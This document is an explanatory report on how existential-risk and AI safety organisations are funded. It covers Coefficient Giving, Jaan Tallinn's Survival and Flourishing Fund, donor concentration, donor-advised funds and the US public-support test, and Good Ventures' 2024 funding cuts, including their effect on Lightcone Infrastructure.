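# Donor concentration in existential-risk organisations: Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and donor-advised funds

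## The two donors and how much of the field they pay for

Existential-risk organisations are non-profits and university groups that work mainly to reduce the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Much of that work now concerns advanced artificial intelligence, though some groups study engineered pandemics, nuclear war or ways to feed people after a disaster that ruins harvests. The organisations include research laboratories such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they resist, as well as training programmes and policy think tanks. Few of them have anything to sell, so they depend on donations, most of which come from a handful of people. The largest donors by a wide margin are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple in the United States. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, has also donated for many years,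 but much less.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz made his fortune by co-founding Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna left a job as a reporter at the Wall Street Journal to work full-time on giving the money away, according to the *Coefficient Giving* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. Tuna explained in an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that instead of hiring, the couple worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate research body that other donors could one day use too. That body became Open Philanthropy, which Tuna chairs and which advises Good Ventures on what to fund. It later changed its name to Coefficient Giving, citing its growing work for other donors as a key reason (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By 2026 the couple had given away more than $5 billion across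 all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

Coefficient finds most of its AI grants through its own research and relatively few through applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). A staff member investigates a possible grant and recommends it. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work writes that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. This speed helps recipients, but two people may end up deciding on most of an organisation's income. Good Ventures makes the final decision about its own money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it sometimes found outstanding opportunities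 that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, and gave some conservative AI policy groups as a possible example.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn made his money as a founding engineer of Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* also lists him as a co-founder of two of the field's older institutions, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund". SFF collects applications and organises their evaluation, and the donors pay the grants. It started with about $2 million from another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Tallinn. In each round, a changing group of evaluators, called recommenders, judges the applicants, and software computes grants from their judgements.

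SFF keeps a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A DAF is an account at a public charity, known as the sponsoring charity. The donor pays money in and later recommends grants. The sponsoring charity legally owns the money as soon as it arrives, and it makes the grants. Sponsors usually follow the donor's advice, but the donor cannot compel them to. A private foundation, by contrast, usually gets its money from one person or family, and it must pay out a minimum each year and publish its grants. With a DAF, a recipient's accounts may show a payment from a community foundation in California even though the decision to give began with Tallinn.

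Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2025 round, which had twelve recommenders and was expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) classified the 89 recipients by their website descriptions and found that about 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Moskovitz joined as a second funder a year later.

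| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Tuna and Moskovitz start Good Ventures | Manifund |
| 2014 | The partnership with GiveWell takes the name Open Philanthropy Project | Kris Yotam's wiki |
| 2015 | It begins to fund AI safety | Coefficient Giving |
| 2019 | SFF starts with Tallinn's money | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |
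| September 2026 | SFF publishes its first round with two funders | Manifund |

Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, as GiveWell (2017) records.

### The share of the field's money

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. The table below uses its edition of 1 November 2026. The percentages are shares of the table's total, which is about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

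| Funder | What it is | 2025, $m | Share | Expected 2026, $m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and others | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with its own funds | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| SFF | Grant rounds for Tallinn, and from 2026 for Moskovitz | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
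| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast multi-donor fund | about 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Astralis Foundation | UK pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Five smaller funders | | 7 | 1% | 78 | 4% |

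One way economists measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add the squares and divide one by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would give the same concentration. It is a little under two for 2025 and about three on the 2026 projections.

The 72% is approximate, and about 70% seems a fair estimate. Manifund counts some dollars twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, and BlueDot makes grants of its own. It also leaves out grants that Coefficient does not publish. Both problems probably understate Coefficient's share. The $409 million may overstate it, however, because it adds two public grant lists, $324.3 million from an AI fund and $85.0 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of the second amount may have little to do with AI. Coefficient's own figure for its technical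 AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025 is $351 million. Using that figure instead gives a share of 69%, and using the AI fund alone gives 67%.

One estimate points to a much lower share. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists spent roughly $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, when Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The comparison with climate was probably loose, since Open Philanthropy did not itemise the estimate and Manifund's other funders together gave only $157 million a year later, but it is still a reason to treat the 72% figure as uncertain.

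The 72% also includes money that Coefficient directed for other donors, so the couple's own share must be somewhat lower. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If outside donors had supplied the same fifth of the AI money, Moskovitz and Tuna would account for about 58% of the field. The true figure is likely higher, because outside donors have leaned towards other causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reported that those who followed Open Philanthropy's advice over about two years gave more than $300 million, mostly to global health. But Open Philanthropy also counted over 20 individual donors whom it advised on significant gifts to AI safety.

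#### The projections for 2026

The 2026 column deserves more caution than the 2025 one. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the Foundation had not published a list of its grants for this work, which it calls AI resilience. Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks, which would include more than AI.

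In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb more money later. But according to a later Coefficient statement, by September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, including $352 million in August. Biosecurity had received another $150 million or more. Berger's warning is therefore out of date, and the $1 billion figure looks about right for AI alone.

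These are commitments, though, and much of the money will reach recipients in later years. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. A year with many such approvals makes Coefficient look larger relative to other funders than it is in cash paid out. Even so, the Epoch renewal alone exceeds the $63.13 million that SFF recommended to 114 organisations in its 2026 main round.

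Funding from SFF, the field's other long-standing source, nearly doubles between the two years in the table. So far, almost all of the increase has come from Moskovitz, who was already the field's dominant donor. He funds $29.03 million of the 2026 main round. Tallinn funds the other $34.10 million, about the same as in 2025. Tallinn's total may still rise, since SFF has not yet published the results of three smaller rounds and he has promised at least $5 million towards a separate prize for safety inspections between AI companies. Tallinn also offered $10 million, and Moskovitz about $5 million, to the first round of Lightcone Commons, one of the five smaller funders in the table.

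Money from new donors has been slow to arrive. In the summer edition of the same list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Since then Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years, but he is hardly new to the field either, having supported AI safety groups since 2023.

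### How much one organisation takes from its largest donor

Donor concentration describes a whole field. The director of a single organisation has more reason to watch its dependence share, the part of its income that comes from its largest donor. The two figures can differ, since a group may take nothing from the field's dominant funder and still rely entirely on one person who accounts for little of the giving in the table above.

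In 2024, an evaluator from that year's SFF round personally estimated that organisations eligible for Good Ventures money received "often 80%" of their funding from one donor. Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety were then about a sixth of their present level. The best evidence for current shares is what organisations and funders have announced.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical AI safety research, reported winning over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters. Longterm Wiki (2026), an automated compilation, reproduces a September 2025 record of a Coefficient grant to FAR.AI for $28.675 million over three years. If the wiki copied the record correctly and FAR.AI included the grant in its total, Coefficient supplied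 up to 95% of that total. Its share of FAR.AI's income in any one year could be well below that, since the other grants may run for shorter periods.

BlueDot Impact seems to be less dependent on Coefficient, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, so Coefficient's share is at least 36%. Coefficient made BlueDot another grant when it handed over its programme for people changing careers, but Manifund doesn't give the amount.

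Coefficient's new grant to Epoch AI averages nearly $23 million a year, roughly 35 times the $646,000 from SFF's 2026 main round. These figures leave out Epoch's other income, so they don't show how much it depends on either funder. Coefficient and SFF count as two funders, but Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient's money and also supplied $542,000 of the SFF grant, with Tallinn supplying the other $104,000. FAR.AI's grant from the same round has a similar make-up, with $771,000 from Moskovitz and at most $104,000 from Tallinn.

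Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If an organisation will take no more than half its income from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures would give more, each dollar from another donor lets the organisation accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. Losing an outside dollar likewise means turning down a dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of 20%, an outside dollar makes room for only 25 cents. Coefficient and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell, which is not an existential-risk organisation, at 20% of its operating expenses.

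### Whether another funder could take over

Relying on one funder for a large share of income is less dangerous when a second funder of similar size is ready to step in. One adviser to large donors has therefore proposed a replacement test, judging over-concentration by whether any other funder could supply most of an organisation's money if the main funder stopped giving. He runs an advisory business and a small fund that might gain from a wider spread of donors, a conflict of interest he discloses. The test is still useful because it can be checked against numbers.

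If the largest donor provides a share *d* of an organisation's income and stops giving, the remaining donors must multiply their giving by 1/(1 − *d*) to replace the lost income. They have to give twice as much if *d* is 50%, five times as much if it is 80%, and twenty times as much if it is 95%.

The same calculation applies to the field. If Coefficient had withdrawn in 2025, the other funders on Manifund's list would have needed to give about 3.6 times what they gave to make up the loss, compared with 7% more if SFF had withdrawn. On the 2026 projections, the multiple for Coefficient improves to about 2.2. That is probably too low, because it counts Moskovitz's money in SFF and Lightcone Commons as coming from other funders, and if he stopped giving through one channel, he might stop giving through the others for the same reason.

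Not all of the remaining money is open to every applicant. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety work. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals. Some groups would also have reasons to refuse particular donors, especially in policy work, where a funder's identity affects how others receive the advice.

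Larger grants are also harder to replace. A new project that needs $200,000 can approach SFF, Manifund, BlueDot and several others, so one refusal need not end it. Redwood Research is to receive more than $35 million a year from Coefficient, and replacing that would take more than half of SFF's 2026 main round. Coefficient is now encouraging its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, and those that do will find it harder to pass the replacement test unless the other funders grow at the same pace.

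## What a donor-advised fund changes for a charity with one main donor

Money from Dustin Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn can reach a charity through a foundation, a donor-advised fund (DAF), a company or the donor's own bank account. The route makes little difference to how much the charity depends on the donor, since the same person decides whether to give and when to stop. But under US tax law, a charity that gets 80% of its income from one donor can pass or fail the main public support test depending on which legal entity makes the payment.

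### Which of the money goes through DAFs

Descriptions of these donors sometimes suggest that nearly all of their giving comes from DAFs. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, says most of Open Philanthropy's grants come from a DAF in Silicon Valley. That was probably true for a time. LittleSis' *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship* reproduces an old statement in which Open Philanthropy said that it "typically" recommended grants to its fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) and that Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of the fund's money.

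The arrangement later became more mixed. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* listed the Good Ventures Foundation first among the entities that most commonly awarded grants, followed by DAFs. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists four kinds of payer: the Good Ventures Foundation, DAFs, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a social welfare organisation, which can lobby much more freely than a charity can. Coefficient gives no amounts for the four, so the DAF share of its AI grants is unknown.

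A payment with SVCF's name on it could have come from an older Good Ventures entity and never have passed through a DAF. According to Good Ventures' *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, the couple set up Good Ventures as a supporting organisation of SVCF, meaning a charity whose tax status rests on its tie to another charity. Impala, a website that compiles tax filings, has an entry for "Good Ventures c/o Silicon Valley Community Foundation" with $99.3 million in grants to four recipients in 2018, and lists that entity as closed since the same year.

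Tallinn's money is easier to trace in the early years. All the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists for its two 2019 rounds, $1.8 million in total, came from its own DAF at SVCF. In the second half of 2020, the DAF supplied $432,000, and Tallinn is listed as the source of $2.7 million. Since then the source column has mostly listed Tallinn, and in 2026 Moskovitz as well. A donor's name in that column doesn't show whether he paid personally or through another DAF. DAFs still have a role, and SFF warns charities that DAF due diligence can delay a payment by one to three months.

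A substantial part of Tallinn's giving goes through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation, which is a business with a stated social purpose. Tallinn is its main client. SFC pays SFF's grants to for-profit companies and processes the grants of SFF's Initiative Committee, which recommends funding outside the regular rounds. The committee's 28 listed grants for 2024 total $16.6 million, including $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and an unconditional gift of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A DAF could not have made that gift, since federal law penalises DAF payments to individuals.

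In *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn puts his grants to final recipients that year at $51 million. If the two figures cover the same period, about a third of his giving went through SFC. The rest may have been DAF money, direct gifts or both.

### How a DAF differs from a private foundation

The rules in this table come from US federal tax law and the forms that charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

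| | Private foundation | DAF |
|---|---|---|
| Who legally decides on a grant | The foundation's board, which the donor may control | The sponsoring charity, on the donor's advice |
| Minimum payout | About 5% of investment assets a year | None for an individual account |
| Public record of grants | Every grant, with recipient and amount | The sponsor's US grants above $5,000, without the account behind each one |
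| Public record of assets | The foundation's own total | One total for all of the sponsor's accounts |
| Names of large contributors | Public | Usually not public |
| How a recipient counts the money as public support | Up to 2% of the recipient's total support | Normally in full |

The difference in legal control rarely affects a grant. Coefficient Giving says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that outside entities have approved more than 99% of the grants it recommended. If one refuses, Coefficient will almost always find another way to pay. The most likely exceptions are recipients that have broken a legal requirement or work in a country where sanctions prevent a grant.

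SVCF makes grants in this area only on Coefficient's recommendation and does little independent evaluation of the work. When SVCF requires reports from recipients for regulatory reasons, Coefficient typically doesn't see them, and it advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. A charity that hopes for renewal must still convince the Coefficient programme officer.

The DAF sponsor's checks can delay a grant. SFF says charities usually receive a speculation grant, its term for a fast early grant, within about 20 business days of approval, not counting any delay from a DAF. For charities outside the United States, Coefficient commonly needs 45 to 90 days to establish that the recipient is equivalent to a US charity or to set up closer monitoring of the money. A three-month delay is a nuisance for an organisation with several funders and healthy reserves, but one waiting for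 80% of its budget may have to postpone hiring.

#### What the donors choose to publish

Most of the DAF grants would be hard to attribute from tax filings alone. Inside Philanthropy's *Why Is This Giant Community Foundation—and its Leader—So Controversial?* complains that it is hard to know what SVCF's technology donors are doing. SVCF has disclosed more than the law requires at least once. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Posts Donor-Advised-Fund Data to Quell Criticism* (2016) reports that the foundation released a searchable catalogue of nearly half a billion dollars in DAF grants made in 2015.

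Coefficient and Tallinn both publish more than the law requires of a DAF adviser. By default, Coefficient posts a grant's purpose and a broad rationale on its website. SFF publishes the donor, amount, purpose and legal recipient of most grants, and for 2025 it also showed how much each group of evaluators had recommended. Tallinn also publishes an annual overview, although no law requires individuals to publish their gifts.

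Some information that would help a charity judge its position is private. Coefficient leaves some grants off its public list and lets recipients decide whether to acknowledge its funding in their publications. Three of the twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round are anonymous, according to *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback and does not generally share applications or evaluations beyond evaluators, affiliates and other possible funders, so a charity that loses its SFF money may never find out why. The sponsors' filings do not show the size of either donor's DAF balance, which makes it hard to estimate how much each has already irrevocably committed to charity.

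### The public-support test

US law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Most existential-risk organisations with US charitable status want to be public charities, because private foundations face the payout rule, a tax on investment income and a near-total ban on lobbying. Other foundations must also do more paperwork before giving to a private foundation. A charity funded by donations usually qualifies as a public charity through the public-support test in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code. Treasury Regulation 1.170A-9(f) sets out the four-step calculation.

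1. Add up the charity's support over five years, which means the current year and the four before it. Gifts, grants and investment income all count towards this total, but fees for the charity's own services generally don't.
2. Take 2% of the total. This is the most that can count as public support from any one ordinary donor, including close relatives and businesses they largely own. A private foundation is subject to the same cap.
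3. Add up the public support. Gifts below the cap count in full, and larger gifts count only up to the cap. Grants from governments and from other publicly supported charities count in full, unless a donor earmarked the money for this particular recipient.
4. Divide public support by total support. The charity passes at one third or more.

Suppose a charity receives $10 million over five years, $8 million from one private foundation and $2 million from small donors. The cap is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. The foundation's gifts therefore add only $200,000 to public support, while the small donors' gifts count in full. Public support is $2.2 million, or 22% of the total, so the charity falls short of one third.

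If the $8 million instead comes from a sponsoring charity such as SVCF, it normally counts in full. SVCF has many donors and legally owns the money, so the regulation treats SVCF as a public source even though one donor recommended the grant.

| Who pays the $8 million | Large donor's money that counts | Small gifts that count | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $0.2 million | $2 million | 22% |
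| Sponsoring charity, from a DAF | $8 million | $2 million | 100% |
| Half from each | $4.2 million | $2 million | 62% |

A donor with both a foundation and a DAF can change the result without moving much money. The charity passes if about $1.13 million of the donor's $8 million, or 14%, comes from the DAF. Without any DAF money, it would need another $1.65 million from small donors to pass, an increase of over 80%. A few mid-sized donors would help much less, because the cap would apply to them too.

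Coefficient tells US grantees that grants from its DAFs at SVCF and the National Philanthropic Trust count as public support, and that grants from the Good Ventures Foundation and the Action Fund do not. Strictly, the latter would count up to 2% of the recipient's total support. A grantee near the threshold has good reason to ask which entity will pay before it signs the agreement. Tallinn's grantees have the same reason to ask, since money from SFC or from Tallinn personally would presumably be subject to the 2% cap.

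#### If the charity falls below one third

A charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify under the facts-and-circumstances test. It must show that it is organised to attract new public or government support on a continuing basis, for example through a real fundraising programme. The IRS then considers other evidence, such as whether the board represents the public or mainly the donor, whether the charity's services are open to the public, and how far its public support exceeds 10%. The example charity, with 22% public support, would have a reasonable chance if it could show active fundraising and an independent board.

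These thresholds also limit a charity's dependence share. If one private foundation gives a share *d* of the charity's support and everyone else gives small amounts, public support is (1 − *d*) + 2%. The charity passes the one-third test if *d* is no more than about 68.7%, and it can try the 10% test if *d* is no more than 92%. At a dependence share of 95%, public support is 7% and the charity fails both tests.

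A charity that passes the test in one year keeps its public charity status for the next, so it normally becomes a private foundation only after failing two years in a row. New charities get five years to build support, provided they can reasonably expect to pass. Charities may also leave out unusual grants, which are large, unexpected gifts that would distort the calculation. A regular grant from a long-standing main donor is unlikely to qualify.

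The public-support test applies to the legal entity that receives the money, which is often not the organisation doing the work. In SFF's 2026 main round, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the receiving charity for seven entries worth up to $3.8 million, of which only $549,000 is for its own general support. The other entries include the Oxford China Policy Lab and a laboratory at the University of Chicago. Such projects can depend almost entirely on one donor without having to pass the test themselves, but the host's combined income must pass it. The test does not apply to for-profit recipients such as Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

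The public support percentage is therefore a poor measure of how many donors a charity has. A charity that reports 100% public support on its tax return may still get most of its money from one person's donor-advised fund. Another with hundreds of small donors and a large foundation grant may report only 35%.

### The proposals to close the DAF route

In December 2017 the Treasury Department and the IRS acknowledged this problem in Notice 2017-73 and said they were considering a rule under which a charity would treat a DAF grant as coming from the donor who had funded the DAF, rather than from the sponsoring charity. In the example above, the $8 million would count as that donor's gift, the 2% cap would apply, and public support would fall from 100% back to 22%. A sponsor's grant would count in full as public support only if the sponsor confirmed that the money had not come from a DAF or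 that no donor had advised the grant.

The case for the change is strong where one donor dominates. The test is supposed to show that a charity answers to a broad public, and SVCF's approval of a Coefficient recommendation adds almost no evidence of that. The best argument against the change is that the donor has permanently given up ownership, so the sponsor could refuse. But with an approval rate above 99%, the power to refuse seems to have little effect on the recipient's independence.

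A stronger objection is that the rule could hurt charities with many small DAF donors. Under the notice, a charity would have to treat all DAF gifts from unidentified donors as coming from one person. If the $2 million of small gifts in the example also came through DAFs and the sponsors withheld the names, only $200,000 of it would count as public support. With another $200,000 from the foundation, public support would be 4%, too low even for the 10% test. Sponsors could avoid this by identifying donors to the charity, but some people use DAFs to give anonymously.

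In November 2023 the Treasury proposed separate DAF rules under section 4966 of the tax code, which puts a 20% tax on a sponsoring charity that makes a forbidden payment from a DAF, such as a grant to an individual. The proposal defined which accounts count as DAFs and who counts as a donor's adviser. One disputed part would have covered some investment advisers who manage both a donor's personal wealth and the DAF's money. The proposal did not change how recipients calculate public support, so finalising it would leave the route open.

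The Treasury had finalised neither proposal by the end of 2025. Coefficient wrote or revised its guidance after it took its new name in November 2025, and it still tells grantees that DAF grants count. The route therefore very likely remained open into 2026, but the rules could have changed after the guidance was written. An organisation whose status depends on DAF grants should check the current regulations and calculate its percentage with the 2% cap applied to its main donor.

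### Money without a deadline

A donor gets the tax deduction when the money enters the DAF, but no federal rule sets a deadline for the money to reach a working charity. Silicon Valley Community Foundation tells prospective clients that they can grant the money "immediately or over time". Critics think too many donors choose to grant it over time. Inside Philanthropy's *How the Silicon Valley Community Foundation Is Encouraging Donors to Actually Give* (2021) cites a 2016 report, *The Giving Code*, which found that many of the region's wealthy residents put money into DAFs and postponed active giving.

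Sponsors reply that DAFs pay out at a much higher rate than the 5% required of foundations. The National Philanthropic Trust, which compiles the figures sponsors usually quote, has put the national payout rate above 20% in recent years. The Trust is itself a large sponsor and holds one of Coefficient's DAFs. SVCF's donors gave out nearly $4.6 billion in 2023, up from $2.6 billion in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024).

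These totals can overstate how much money sponsors send to working charities. InfluenceWatch reports that SVCF granted $1.8 billion in 2017, about 16% of its assets, but $725.5 million of that went to other grantmaking institutions. The largest single grant went to Fidelity Charitable, another DAF sponsor. Without the transfers to grantmakers, the rate falls to just under 10%, which is still nearly twice the foundation minimum. That rate is probably too low, since some of those institutions may have spent the money quickly. Inside Philanthropy gives a lower total for the year, $1.3 billion, so the total is also uncertain. An average for all accounts also doesn't show how many of them paid out nothing.

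Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn give away large sums every year, so money sitting undistributed in DAFs doesn't look like the main problem with them. A DAF even gives their grantees a little protection, because donors can't take the money back if their fortunes shrink or they lose interest in philanthropy. But they can still recommend that it go to a different charity. A minimum payout wouldn't prevent that, since a donor could give away far more than 5% a year and still drop a whole field. A signed multi-year grant protects a charity much better.

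## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some fields in 2024

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas of work, although it expected its total giving to keep growing. Most existential-risk organisations probably kept their grants, but Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the best known, lost Good Ventures' support entirely. Its leader began a long public argument about what the field's largest donor would fund.

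### What Good Ventures announced

The cuts followed a rapid expansion. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive reported that in two years the organisation had more than doubled its staff to about 110, nearly doubled its annual giving to over $750 million and added five programme areas (Berger, 2024).

Good Ventures said that working on so many things had "stretched us too thin". It would leave a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and by default would enter no new causes in the near term. If its yearly giving was about $750 million, 5% would be roughly $37 million, slightly more than SFF's whole 2025 round. Some of the cuts were unrelated to existential risk, such as those to work on animals.

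Alexander Berger gave Open Philanthropy's response in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money or career. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes, and warned that his staff would now set a higher bar for grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention.

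Neither organisation published a list of the areas, so readers inferred most of them. Berger gave one example, research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, a topic often called digital minds. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. One commenter on Berger's post listed wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Readers added the rationality community because of Lightcone's experience. This is a loose group of people who try to improve how they reason and who worried about AI early.

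Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, lost support in several of these areas. A contributor to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* reported that another donor, The Navigation Fund, had agreed to sustain its insect work through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor thought Rethink Priorities had also lost significant money for research on digital sentience, but called that estimate speculative.

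The decision also influenced grants outside the excluded areas. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*, Open Philanthropy said it was moving its funding of effective altruism student groups elsewhere partly because Good Ventures wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, and partly because these small grants took a lot of energy to do well.

Good Ventures told the directly affected grantees before it published the news. Berger apologised to them for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. In these announcements, neither he nor Good Ventures gave a timetable or promised exit grants (final grants that give an organisation time to replace a departing donor).

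### The reasons Moskovitz gave

Moskovitz told critics in the forum discussion that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had wrongly treated their other resources as unlimited too. He said every cause took some of his energy, and causes he doubted took more. For example, he had thought about insect welfare for a long time but was not convinced that it deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing. He had deferred to his advisers "for a really long time, until it became too much".

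Reputation was also one of Moskovitz's reasons, though he objected when people reduced them to public relations. He at first agreed with a critic's guess that he wanted to avoid work that was "weird" or might harm his public image, then withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think fears about AI depended on machines becoming conscious. But he also listed stress, political influence and his sense of responsibility for whatever his money paid for, and he did not want to find out that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

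A commenter suggested that Moskovitz could endow an independent grantmaker and leave the choices to it. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. This had already happened in San Francisco, where local people blamed him and Tuna for backing Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. In 2019 they had funded a group that later supported Boudin, but the grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for him.

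Moskovitz's limited attention therefore explains the cuts only in combination with his doubts about the causes. Another commenter asked why digital minds should take up more of a donor's time than the much larger field of technical AI safety. By Moskovitz's account, he would tolerate anxiety about retaliation for his national political work because he believed in it, but he would not tolerate smaller burdens from causes he doubted. A grantee in one of those causes could not have kept its funding just by demanding less of his time.

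Moskovitz and his critics also disagreed about how the cuts would affect other donors. He thought the movement had become less appealing to them and hoped they would now share the costs and the decisions. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, thought the unusual research that Good Ventures was dropping had helped attract donors such as Tallinn. Both men relied mostly on their own impressions.

### What Lightcone Infrastructure lost

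Lightcone is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared, and Lighthaven, a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $4.5 million in Open Philanthropy grants over two years from September 2022. The wiki's source check failed for this entry, so the amount may be wrong, but Open Philanthropy confirmed it supported Lightcone in September 2022.

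The withdrawal from Lightcone began before 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two further grants totalling $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 exit grant for everything else. Habryka recalled that, after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told him it would not fund his other projects, while he still expected to explain what they needed. One was Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to help more donors give to this kind of work. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear this, since he wanted more donors too.

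The 2024 decision also ended the support for LessWrong. The $2.59 million works out at about $1.3 million a year, a reasonable estimate of the income Lightcone lost in this second step. Late in 2024 Habryka appealed to the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's spending at that rate. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* quotes Habryka's explanation that two of Lightcone's three biggest funders had gone, leaving only SFF.

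Lightcone's accounts for 2025 show how much it needed from donors.

| Item, 2025 | $m |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1m of mortgage interest | 3.6 |
| Lighthaven's income from clients | –3.2 |
| LessWrong and other projects, net of income | 1.7 |
| Mortgage interest postponed from 2024 | 1.0 |
| **Needed from donations** | **3.1** |

Donors gave almost exactly that amount. Nearly a third of the gap was the postponed interest payment, so Good Ventures' departure was not the only reason for the appeal. Without that payment, Lightcone would have needed $2.1 million, and the lost $1.3 million a year would have covered about 60% of that.

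Some of the replacement money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommended $1.311 million for Lightcone in its 2025 round. SFF had already awarded $150,000 of this as a speculation grant. Another $500,000 was a matching pledge, which SFF would pay only as Lightcone raised money from others, so Lightcone could count on $811,000. The full $1.311 million would be about 42% of a year's donations at the 2025 level, so Lightcone still relied heavily on one donor, now Tallinn. One of the round's three groups of evaluators recommended $1.245 million of the total, and its members may not serve in the next round. SFF also named Lightcone as the receiving charity for $1.2 million in grants to four other projects, but that money did not help pay for LessWrong.

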